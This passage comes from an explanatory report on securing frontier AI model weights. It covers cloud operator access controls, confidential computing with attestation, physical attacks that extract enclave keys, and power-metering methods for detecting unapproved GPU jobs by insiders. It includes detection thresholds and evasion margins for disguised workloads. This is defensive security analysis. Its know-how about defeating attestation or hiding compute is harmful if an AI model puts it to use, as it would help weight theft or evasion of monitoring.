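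The announcement's explicit promise, though, covers only customers' prompts and the model's answers. It says only that attested services handle the weights. The same measures probably protect the weights too, since an operator who can't sign in to a machine can't easily copy anything from it, but a developer would want that promise in writing.

### Google and Microsoft

Other cloud providers do not necessarily promise what AWS promises for Nitro. Google Cloud's best-known controls on its staff are Access Transparency, which gives customers a log of what Google personnel do with their content, and Access Approval, which lets customers require their approval before such access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets Azure customers approve or refuse a support engineer's request to see their data. Both companies make exceptions, including for legal demands and some emergencies.

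An approval step is useful because it gives an AI developer a chance to refuse access and a record to read later, but staff can still get in once somebody approves. Amazon makes the stronger claim that no such access exists.

All three companies check firmware with hardware they designed themselves. Google uses a security chip called Titan, and Microsoft developed a comparable design called Cerberus. Like a measured launch, these checks can detect altered firmware but do not limit what administrators may do.

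Google and Microsoft come closest to Amazon's claim with confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the provider's own software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that Google's Confidential VMs with Confidential Space, Azure's Confidential VMs and Nitro provide some of the guarantees a confidential AI service needs. Nitro is their only example of restricted operator access. Google and Microsoft have extended confidential computing to certain machines with Nvidia's H100 accelerators, so a developer gets the protection only if it chooses those machines.

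Outside reviews of these services can be narrow as well. In 2024 Google hired NCC Group to review how one of its storage products is designed to protect encryption keys, and the review took ten person-days. It has no bearing on whether a Google administrator could reach model weights in an accelerator's memory.

A promise to keep cloud staff away from customers' data does not obviously cover Google's own Gemini models, because Google is both the developer and the cloud provider.

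### A rogue operator and a provider acting as a company

Nitro's defenses are most convincing against one dishonest employee. That person can run only a short list of commands, none of which reveals customer data, and each use leaves a record. Redford and Kuan also judged that the procedures for reviewing and releasing the software would prevent anyone with an operator's access, or even a Nitro developer's, from adding unauthorized functions to it.

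Amazon's review procedures can stop a rogue developer, but its executives could change those procedures. Amazon designs the cards, writes their firmware and signs the updates. It can also replace the hypervisor on a live server with almost no noticeable effect on the customer. These abilities help it fix security flaws quickly, but they would also let the company, if it chose, install a version that revealed customer data.

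NCC Group's report gives no assurance about later technical changes, or about departures from policy that Amazon might choose or be compelled to make. AWS's customer agreement also allows for binding government orders, though AWS promises to notify the customer of them unless the law forbids it. AWS also reserves the right to change its services.

The dispute around Clinton's reply was liveliest over whether a provider would ever do this. Habryka gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft has an espionage team capable of extracting a competitor's weights, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Karnofsky doubted that there are teams whose job is to steal from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable.

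Habryka supposed that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that stealing Claude's weights would raise Microsoft's chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain would be 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would break even if exposure cost the company 30 percent of its value.

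Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, rejected this reasoning. He replied that stealing a customer's trade secrets would almost certainly be a felony, and that executives who face prison do not treat such a crime as a bet on the share price. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed plain fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain. Both points have some force, and Habryka's numbers are guesses. Redford and Kuan also argue from incentives, saying that Amazon's employees have no reason to want access to customers' data and that such access would damage the business. Their argument is persuasive for a retailer's sales records but less so for the weights of a frontier model, when the customer is also a competitor.

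Even so, Nitro makes a theft by the company much harder to arrange. An executive who might otherwise need only a willing administrator would need engineers to write the altered software, get it through testing and signing, and deploy it. Any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. Amazon's leadership could try to avoid this by sending a team to the hardware instead. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that the company strictly controls entry to its data centers, but in this scenario the executives control the staff who decide who gets in. Nitro's published design gives little reason to think that the memory of a running server would withstand such a team, and NCC Group did not consider the question.

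### Bare metal and the developer's own building

Part of the guarantee still holds on Amazon's own bare-metal servers. These have no hypervisor to receive commands, so the Nitro Controller manages the main board through its private connection to the BMC and through the Security Chip. The customer's software has exclusive use of the processors, but the chip stops it from rewriting the server's firmware. Amazon's staff can still use only their fixed set of commands.

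Another company's "bare metal" server may have an ordinary BMC with ordinary administrator accounts, so the term does not guarantee that operators have no way in. The customer has to ask who holds those accounts.

Amazon also installs Nitro hardware in customers' buildings, as Outposts. An added device, the Nitro Security Key, helps protect the encryption key for the drive that holds the system's firmware. But the guarantee changes, because Amazon no longer controls access to the building. AWS (2026) makes the customer responsible for physical security and for ensuring that, except in emergencies, only people Amazon has approved can get to the equipment. The equipment may carry tamper monitoring. Anyone relying on an Outpost has to trust the building's guards and contractors as well as Amazon's engineering.

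A site that Anthropic leases or OpenAI operates doesn't get these protections automatically. The developer or a partner has to decide whether administrators can log in to servers, who controls the BMCs and what happens in an emergency. They could copy Amazon's pattern of fixed commands, no shell and separate hardware for debugging. That would be easier for servers that answer customers' queries, which do the same thing all day, than for research clusters. Amazon can reproduce a rare fault on a test machine, but a fault that appears only when thousands of accelerators train a model together may be impossible to reproduce elsewhere, so the engineers who have to fix it will want to log in.

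Nitro also does not restrain the developer's own staff in a rented cloud. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats that as a separate task, for which customers can build locked-down machine images. Encryption does not protect weights from these insiders by default either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who controls a developer's administrator account with the cloud provider may be able to change the rules on who can use the decryption key.

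The same gap applies to off-the-books computer use. If one of the developer's cluster engineers starts an unapproved job, Amazon's systems record that a machine started, as they would for any customer. The controls that prevent Amazon's staff from accessing the weights also prevent them from seeing what the job is doing.

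## The view that models should stay encrypted while they run

Supporters of confidential computing want model weights to stay secret even from someone who can log in to the server, whereas Amazon built Nitro to keep its staff from logging in. They would run the model in memory that the hardware protects from the machine's administrators. An administrator with full control of the hypervisor would then find only encrypted data, and a developer could rent machines from a competitor without trusting the competitor's employees.

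"Encrypted while they run" is a slightly loose description, because the accelerator needs readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights, but only inside a protected area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine running ordinary software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. The confidential virtual machines that Google and Microsoft rent out work this way.

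### From an encrypted file to a running model

On a server with Nvidia accelerators, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A key service, which is a system that stores encryption keys and decides who may use them, holds the key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. Its processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
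3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode of its own and signs a report on its hardware and firmware.
4. The virtual machine sends this signed evidence (the attestation) to the key service, along with a public key it has just created.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved hardware, firmware and software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only this virtual machine can open it.
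6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them in its own memory, which the rest of the server cannot read.

The exchange with the key service follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design. The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The check typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual queries. NVIDIA also publishes a blueprint that applies the same sequence to Kubernetes, the system OpenAI uses to schedule its jobs.

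Unlike a measured launch of the hypervisor, this sequence doesn't require the developer to trust the hypervisor, because a snapshot of the virtual machine would contain encrypted memory.

### Who leaves the trusted group and who stays

If the hardware works as its makers intend, the people who administer the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the storage or the network cannot read the weights through their ordinary administrative access, so the developer no longer has to trust them to keep the weights secret. They can still switch off a server or delete a file, because confidential computing does not keep a service running.

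Other people keep a great deal of power:

| Who stays in the trusted group | What that person or company could do | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the key service | Release the key to the wrong machine | Log every release; run the key service in protected memory |
| Anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the key | Grant themselves permission to decrypt the weights | Keep this group very small |
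| Authors of the approved software | Write a program that leaks the weights | Let the other parties audit the source code |
| Engineers who run the build system | Add code that the audited source does not contain | Have several parties build the program and compare the results |
| Whoever approves software for the list | Admit a harmful program, or leave an old and flawed one on the list | Remove retired versions promptly |
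| Makers of the processors and accelerators | Ship a flawed design, or lose control of the keys behind attestation | Patch known flaws; search for unknown ones |

A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider has both physical and network access to it. The provider would then hold both the encrypted weights and the means of decrypting them, which is what the developer was trying to avoid. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, but it must then protect the keys itself and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that software could let a malicious program pass as an approved one.

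A chip maker can also be the one that checks the evidence about its own hardware. Nvidia runs a service that verifies evidence from its own GPUs. The AI developer Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority to check attestations for the encrypted version of its hosted service, Model Vault. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the verifier as independent. It is independent of Cohere and the cloud operator, but on a server with an Intel processor, Intel both made the processor and judges the evidence about it.

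The remaining group should still be much smaller than the one it replaces. With five people instead of the 50 in Nevo's illustration, the chance of at least one thief would fall from about 64 percent to about 10 percent. Requiring two of them to approve each change to the rules would lower the chance further. But many of the people who remain work for the developer, so confidential computing does more to exclude a cloud provider's staff than it does to exclude the developer's senior security engineers.

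### Off-books jobs

The key service can also make it harder to run a model without a record, by releasing the key only to an inference program that always writes a query log. If a cluster engineer started a different program on idle machines, that program would get no key and could not use the encrypted weights. Unlike an ordinary logging rule, this restriction would apply to everyone who needs the weights.

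For this to work, the program has to stop answering queries when it cannot confirm that its log entries have arrived, because administrators outside the enclave control its outside connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging each use of the key service. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until the approved inference service needs to decrypt the weights, which would make an unexpected request easier to spot.

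The method suits a public-facing service better than a research cluster. A program that loads and runs models can be generic, so one approved version may work for many models with few changes. Researchers change their code constantly, and every change to a measured program alters its fingerprint. Someone would have to approve each new version, or approve a flexible program that lets researchers run almost anything. The flexible program would be tempting, but it would remove most of the protection against insiders on that cluster.

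Encrypting one model's weights also does not stop an engineer from using the company's accelerators for another model, such as one that anyone can download.

### What the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design assumes

The 2025 paper assumes a powerful attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suppose that this person controls every machine, storage system and network outside the enclave, whether through a cyberattack or as an insider. They also assume that the model's owner, the cloud provider and the user do not trust one another. (Pattern Labs now calls itself Irregular.)

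In this design, the provider's software on the host starts the enclave and passes messages to and from it through one fixed channel. The program inside the enclave fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, loads the model and answers queries. It must do nothing else with the weights. The program contains no secrets when it starts, so the developer can show its source code to the provider and even to users. Each party can then build the program independently and check that its copy matches the one in use.

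The paper covers only inference, not training or fine-tuning. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup elsewhere could defeat the whole scheme. If a developer trains the model on ordinary servers, readable copies of the weights exist before the protected service receives them. They suggest either hardening the training servers and destroying the readable copies afterwards, or training inside enclaves, which would also keep the weights from the developer's own employees. They consider enclave training suitable for models that need one of RAND's top two security levels, at which RAND strongly recommends confidential computing.

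The authors identify several weaknesses in the available hardware:

- Some accelerators have no confidential mode. A developer can attach one to an enclave on the processor, but the data then travel between the two unencrypted, and the authors say that this arrangement is "not airtight."
- Large models run on many accelerators at once. The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the security of the connections between accelerators out of scope.
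- The safest place for the key service is inside an enclave, but some enclaves have no permanent storage and no repeatable source of secret random numbers. The developer would have to keep one running all the time and store the keys in its memory.
- Flaws in the hardware may allow someone with physical access to read protected memory. The authors count this among the risks inherent in the technology, some of which a developer might treat as out of scope.

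These gaps lend some support to Habryka's reading of the paper, but the paper is a design guide and does not assess Anthropic's servers or anyone else's.

Nvidia has since narrowed the second gap. Its Blackwell accelerators can encrypt traffic among up to eight GPUs in one server. Nvidia says its newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale confidential computing platform.

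### What the protection costs

An early study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found that encryption reduced computing power by less than 9 percent on average on the previous generation of accelerators, and by almost nothing for the largest model it tested on an H100. A developer would probably leave encryption off if it used a third of the developer's computing power.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with protection on and off, using one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 accelerators. NVIDIA did a similar test on an HGX B300 server, a later Blackwell model.

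| Workload | Accelerators | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 B200 | Under 1% of throughput in most tests; 6.5% in the worst |
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 B200s | 1.5% of throughput |
| Same model and answer length | 8 B200s | About 3% of throughput |
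| Same model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 14% of throughput |
| Training, two models of 41 and about 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training, the 41-billion model at lower numerical precision | 8 B200s | 24% more time per step |
| Inference, Qwen3.5-397B (NVIDIA's test) | HGX B300 server | 1–7.5% of throughput |

The GPUs do their arithmetic at almost full speed, and the losses come from communication. Each instruction that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, a common inference program sent about 185 instructions for each step of an answer, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. The largest losses in the table occurred because the standard software made the GPU wait while each new token traveled back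 to the processor. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated that wait by moving the transfer to a separate worker.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is the other main source of delay, and software cannot remove it. This encryption slowed the shared operations that large models depend on by about 10 percent. The delay is greater for training and for models split across more GPUs, because both exchange more data. It is also significant for short answers, because processing the prompt requires heavy traffic among the GPUs and a short answer leaves little time to make up the loss.

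Both sets of results come from interested parties, since Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and Nvidia sells the chips. But the results broadly agree, and both sources describe their setups in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Nvidia's headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance is a little high, since only two of the 14 settings it tested lost 2 percent or less, and the average loss was about 4 percent.

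These figures are of little use for estimating the overhead of training a frontier model, which requires many servers to work together, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They report that confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so data must take a slow route through the processors at both ends. The overhead of training across thousands of accelerators could therefore be much higher than 13 percent. A newer standard called TDISP would let devices such as GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly. Tinfoil (2026) expects TDISP to solve slow device encryption once software such as the Linux kernel supports it.

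Confidential mode also disables detailed timing and profiling on the GPU, because these tools could leak what is in protected memory. Engineers trying to find out why a training run has slowed down lose some of their best tools, as do security teams trying to see what the GPUs are doing.

### Frontier models in 2026

Nvidia now markets confidential computing directly to frontier developers. On October 21, 2026, it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run models on dedicated servers in another company's cloud while managing the software themselves. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault. CoreWeave and Microsoft's Azure are among the clouds that support Nvidia's confidential computing. A bare-metal version would let developers keep out the provider's hypervisor and still have encrypted memory.

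NVIDIA also names SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, as a customer. SpaceXAI works with Dell to protect its model weights on Blackwell machines in customers' own buildings. Apple is another named customer, but its Private Cloud Compute service mainly protects users' data. Google has previewed Gemini on Blackwell systems through Google Distributed Cloud, its product for customers' own sites, according to Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand Partnership to Forward Agentic and Physical AI*. The same announcement included confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs.

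Cohere and SpaceXAI have reason to want this protection, because a company that installs its model in a customer's building gives the customer's administrators custody of the weights and can't rely on its own guards or staff rules there.

There is less evidence that the largest developers protect their main services this way. OpenAI runs some of ChatGPT's most demanding inference on Google Cloud's A4X Max machines, as NVIDIA reports, and Google is extending support for confidential computing to those machines. That gives OpenAI the option, but doesn't show that OpenAI uses it. Anthropic helped write the 2025 design, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has deployed it. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both companies will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. It argues that such services would protect weights as well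 as users' queries, since a thief would have to break the same defenses to get either.

Mixed hardware makes adoption harder. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, and elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reported in April 2026 that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If a developer encrypts its weights on Nvidia machines but runs the same weights on unprotected chips elsewhere, an insider with access to those chips can steal the weights without breaking the encryption.

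Surveys make the technology look more common than this. VentureBeat cites research by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the market researcher IDC, in which 75 percent of organizations said they were adopting it, but only 18 percent already used it in production and the other 57 percent were running pilots. The figures cover organizations in general, so they are a poor guide to what frontier developers do with their weights.

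Encrypted training lags behind encrypted inference. Nvidia advertises protection for the whole life of a model, including its training data, but none of the customer stories it features involves training a frontier model. Asad and Grunseid's training tests used eight accelerators. Unless a developer has gone much further without disclosing it, readable copies of new weights still exist on its training clusters, where its most privileged engineers work.

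### Cheap physical access

The main objection is that confidential computing may fail against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that such a person could extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier that year, researchers had broken similar protections on machines with an older type of memory.

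The finding also affects Nvidia's GPUs, because their protection relies on a confidential virtual machine on the processor. Some of the keys the researchers extracted are used to sign attestations. An attacker with one of these keys could make an unprotected machine appear protected. A key service that accepted the false attestation would release the key to the weights, so a break-in at one server could undermine the checks on others.

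Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to resist. Intel acknowledged the research in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) and said that the research did not change this position.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier found that answer inadequate. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) wrote that enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. Cloud customers buy them because somebody else has the machine. Rob Stubbs, commenting on the post, thought Schneier expected too much of a processor. Stubbs saw the main benefits of enclaves as protecting data from malicious software on the same machine and checking what the machine is running, neither of which depends on stopping a physical attack.

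Each is right about a different kind of insider. A hypervisor administrator who works remotely can't use the 2025 research without help at the site. A technician at the rack has physical access but, according to a report that Schneier quotes, must also control the server's operating system. If a provider separates those two jobs, a lone insider needs an accomplice. But the provider employs people in both jobs, so the research most weakens the claim that a developer no longer has to trust the company that houses its machines. The executive-backed team that Habryka feared could also have both kinds of access.

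The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated aim, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote it, is to make an attack by the machine's operator no longer economically or logically worthwhile, which also depends on the value of the target. An attack with $1,000 of equipment might not be worth the risk of getting caught if the target is one company's payroll records, but the weights of a frontier model are worth far more. The researchers demonstrated a weakness in processors, but neither SecurityWeek nor Schneier reports that anyone has used it against an AI developer.

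### Protecting the machine itself

One answer is to redesign the encryption. The strongest forms scramble the same data differently each time, so someone watching the memory cannot recognize repeated contents. Early enclaves could do this because they encrypted no more than 256 megabytes. A modern server may have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method would seriously slow it, according to a passage quoted by one of Schneier's commenters. As a stopgap, the researchers suggested adding changing values to the data before encryption. That would require a custom memory layout, and it would fix servers already in use only if their owners could change how those servers store data.

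Another option is to build the server so that nobody can open it unnoticed. Stubbs suggested the kind of anti-tamper protection found in hardware security modules, small devices that store cryptographic keys. A tamper-evident enclosure may deter a thief by showing that somebody has opened it, but it cannot bring back copied weights. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it would protect the weights better, but this is difficult at the scale of an AI rack. A hardware security module is small and rarely needs repair, whereas an AI rack needs heavy cooling and many cables, and technicians regularly replace its parts. Each repair would set off the protection, and whoever had the authority to restore the machine afterwards would join the trusted group.

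Some of these features are also hard to verify remotely. One of Schneier's commenters noted that soldering memory in place would not solve the problem, partly because a customer has no good way to check that it is soldered. The same is true of a locked case, unless its sensors contribute to the attestation.

A developer could guard its servers without new chips by keeping them in a separate locked room, requiring two people to be present for every repair, and sending the camera footage to a company other than the one that employs the technicians. In a rented cloud, the developer would want some control over the guards or the footage, since the provider's executives could otherwise override both safeguards. These measures are expensive if the model runs in dozens of ordinary data centers, but more practical at a site like the ones Anthropic leases, where every machine serves one company.

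Proof of location would help the key service detect false attestations. A standard attestation identifies a chip and its software but does not necessarily show where the chip is. The key service could also require evidence that the machine is in an approved building, for example by checking it against a register of installed hardware or timing its replies to trusted machines nearby. An outsider with a stolen signing key would then find it harder to pass off a machine elsewhere as an approved server. The check would help much less against the provider's own staff, whose machines are already in an approved building.

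Nvidia's 2026 system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, uses Nvidia's own Vera processors, so its protected area does not depend on the Intel and AMD designs that the researchers broke. This doesn't show that Vera would resist a similar attack, and Nvidia does not promise in its description of the system that it would protect against someone who opens the rack. Nvidia also supports confidential computing on smaller Rubin systems built around x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. A developer that rents "Rubin" machines would need to ask which processor they contain and whether the processor's maker now counts physical attacks as in scope.

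## The view that off-books use can be caught by measuring the machines

An off-books job may leave no entry in the query log, but it still uses electricity. A busy accelerator draws several times as much power as an idle one, no matter who started the job. On this view, a developer can find unapproved jobs by comparing the measured use of the machines with the list of approved jobs and requiring an explanation for any difference.

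The main attraction of measurement is that it doesn't rely on the layers beneath the access controls, as a permission check does. A meter on a server's power supply, for example, works the same way whether or not somebody has tampered with the operating system. The meter also works when the server encrypts its memory, so a developer can use it alongside confidential computing.

Most of the research is about how outside inspectors could check whether a company or country is keeping an agreement that limits AI training, so it assumes that the whole organization running the machines can't be trusted. A developer looking for one rogue employee has an easier task, because most of its staff will cooperate. But inspectors can treat any undeclared training run as suspicious, and a developer can't, because its research cluster trains models all day.

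### From inventory to investigation

The procedure has seven steps:

1. List every accelerator the company owns or rents, including spares and test machines, with its server and its meter.
2. Keep a ledger of approved jobs, showing who approved each one, which accelerators it may use, when it starts and stops, and its settings.
3. Estimate how much power each job should draw.
4. Measure how much power the machines actually draw, with meters that the people running the jobs cannot alter.
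5. Subtract the expected use from the measured use. The remainder is the residual.
6. Raise an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold that ordinary errors rarely reach.
7. Investigate each alarm.

Many alarms will have harmless causes, such as a technician's test after a repair or a crashed program that never released its accelerators. The investigator therefore needs evidence from the server itself and should not depend on its administrator to collect it.

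For a given period, the residual is

R = M − (B + J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ)

where M is the measured energy, B is the energy the machines would use if they all sat idle, and each J is the extra energy that one approved job should add. If the errors in these quantities are independent, the typical error (standard deviation) of the residual is

σ_R = √(σ_M² + σ_B² + σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows more slowly than the number of jobs, but errors shared across jobs add up. If a forecasting method underestimates every training job by 5 percent, the residual will be too high by 5 percent of the training total. Measuring for longer reduces random errors but makes a short job harder to notice.

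A developer could also compare the accelerator-hours used with those approved. This avoids forecasting power, since a job approved for 64 accelerators should occupy 64 accelerators. But the usual evidence that an accelerator is busy comes from its own counters, which software reads and reports, while power is easier to measure from outside the machine.

### A 64-accelerator job among 10,000

Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators in servers of eight. Each accelerator, with its share of the server's processors, memory and fans, draws 1 kW when busy and 0.2 kW when idle. These round figures are close to the measurements by Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. Their server, which had eight Nvidia H100s, drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model, or 0.23 and 0.99 kW per accelerator.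 Newer hardware draws more. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a paper on predicting the power use of AI jobs, gives a rated power of 700 watts for the H100 and 1,200 watts for the GB200.

Approved jobs keep 9,936 accelerators busy, and the ledger lists the other 64 as idle. An insider starts a job on those 64. It adds

64 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 51.2 kW

to a computing load that is now 10,000 kW, or about 0.5 percent. A site meter with an error of 1 percent could be wrong by 100 kW, about twice what the job adds. If the meter also covers the cooling, the job is an even smaller share of the reading. On each of the eight servers the insider uses, however, the power rises from 1.6 to 8 kW.

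Forecast errors also weaken the site comparison. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts a server's power during training with an average error of 11.4 percent. Suppose the approved work consists of about 155 jobs, each using 64 accelerators and each with an independent error of that size, or 7.3 kW. Their combined error is 7.3 × √155, or about 91 kW. Combined with the meter's 100 kW error, the total is about 135 kW. If the model made the same error on every job, the forecasts alone would be wrong by more than 1,100 kW.

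For a server's own meter, 5 percent is a reasonable error to assume. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports validating the server-level counters to within 5 percent on the Frontier supercomputer and within 1 percent on another system, Portage. A further assumption in the table is that a server's idle power varies by 0.1 kW.

| Where the meter is | Expected power | Added by the unapproved job | Typical error | Added power ÷ error |
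|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 9,949 kW | 51.2 kW | 135 kW | 0.4 |
| Server that should be idle | 1.6 kW | 6.4 kW | 0.13 kW | 50 |
| Server with an approved job on four of its eight accelerators | 4.8 kW | 3.2 kW | 0.60 kW | 5 |

The threshold has to allow for the number of comparisons. If the developer checks 1,250 servers every five minutes, it makes 360,000 comparisons a day. With normally distributed errors, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce nearly 500 false alarms a day, too many to investigate. A threshold of five would produce about one every ten days. Real errors don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so the developer would have to set the threshold by trial.

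An alarm threshold of five standard deviations is about 0.64 kW on a server that should be idle, so even one busy accelerator would set off the alarm. On the half-used server the threshold is about 3 kW, so the alarm would barely catch a job that used all four free accelerators and miss one that used two. A developer can avoid much of this problem by assigning whole servers to one job at a time.

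### Improving the forecasts and the readings

Forecasting power draw from the manufacturer's rating is simple but inaccurate. Newkirk and colleagues found errors of 27 to 37 percent with this method, because even demanding training jobs drew only about 76 percent of the 10.2 kW rating. In the worked example, a ledger based on rated power would overstate the site's expected load by more than 2.5 MW, about 50 times what the unapproved job adds, so the residual would be negative even with the insider's job running.

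The ledger must also record each job's settings. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same server, changing only how many images it processed at a time, and the median power rose from 4.68 to 6.26 kW. Administrators can also cap each GPU's power, and a forecast that omitted the cap could be badly wrong. *Green500* (2026), an account of measuring a cluster for an energy-efficiency ranking, describes running one benchmark on 80 GPU servers with caps of 350, 500 and 700 watts.

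Running the approved job once under supervision and measuring its power draw gives a better forecast. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) compared the energy cost of computation on several Nvidia A100s of the same model and found differences of only 2 to 3 percent. If supervised runs cut the forecasting error to 3 percent, the threshold on the half-used server would fall from about 3 kW to 1.4 kW, low enough to catch an unapproved job on two accelerators. This method suits an inference service, which repeats the same work, but it would slow down researchers, who try new configurations all the time and would have to measure each one first.

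The GPU's built-in power sensor is the cheapest source of readings, but it has serious flaws. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked many of them against an external meter. The sensor's error was about 5 percent, or more than 30 watts on a GPU drawing 700, although Nvidia's documentation listed it as 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power during only a quarter of the running time. Readings for one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Such errors matter less for a job that runs steadily for hours.

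External meters can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes an instrument connected to the power supplies of a server with four H100s. The instrument was accurate to within 0.07 percent of the reading plus 0.04 percent of the measuring range. Few companies would put a laboratory instrument on every server, and the worked example shows that they wouldn't need to.

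A more practical choice is the power distribution unit, the device in each rack that supplies electricity to the servers. Latif and colleagues took their server readings from these units, and *Green500* logged its readings from them over the network into an ordinary monitoring database. Data centers may therefore already have suitable meters, although many units would need to measure each outlet or group of outlets separately to isolate one server.

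A server's meter still cannot separate the jobs that share the server. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes trying to measure one training job through the server's management interface. On a server shared with other users, the reading overstated the job's energy by a factor of about 11. On a server reserved for the job, the reading was still 3.9 times the GPU's own figure, because it included seven idle GPUs, the main processor and the fans. This is a problem for a researcher measuring one job, but it matters less for reconciliation, which compares the whole server's reading with everything the ledger allows on it.

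### Recognizing the kind of work

Reconciliation means checking whether the machines did more work than the ledger records. It could miss an insider who replaces approved work with other work, such as training a private version of a model on a server approved only for answering queries. Several research teams have therefore tried to identify the kind of work from the physical traces it leaves.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects whether a GPU is training a model. It uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic to and from the GPU. Training stands out partly because it requires about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens. The extra computation comes from working backward through the model after each forward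 run to calculate how to change the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put the sensor outside the computer. They clamped a probe around the cables that supply one GPU and measured the current 10 million times a second. A classifier then sorted each five-second recording into training, inference or other computation. The clearest sign of training was a brief change in the pattern of the current when the program updated the model's weights.

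Both methods learn from examples of the work they are supposed to catch. In the study closest to reconciling power with a ledger, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained the detection algorithm only on recordings of approved work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The algorithm then scored Kimpson's other recordings, including training disguised in several ways, by how much they differed from the approved work. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive five-second windows differed too much.

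A site meter can also reveal a very large training run. Its accelerators compute together and then exchange results roughly once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down.

| Study | Measurement | Hardware and data | Question | Performance on unfamiliar or undeclared work | False alarms |
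|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | GPU counters, once a second | 9 GPU models; 1,404 runs | Training or not? | 97.6% accuracy on ordinary work it had not seen; 43–87% on the hardest disguised work | 3.06% of other work labeled as training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to the GPU | 1 H200; 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads | Training, inference or other? | 97% accuracy on models it had not seen | 3% of all labels wrong |
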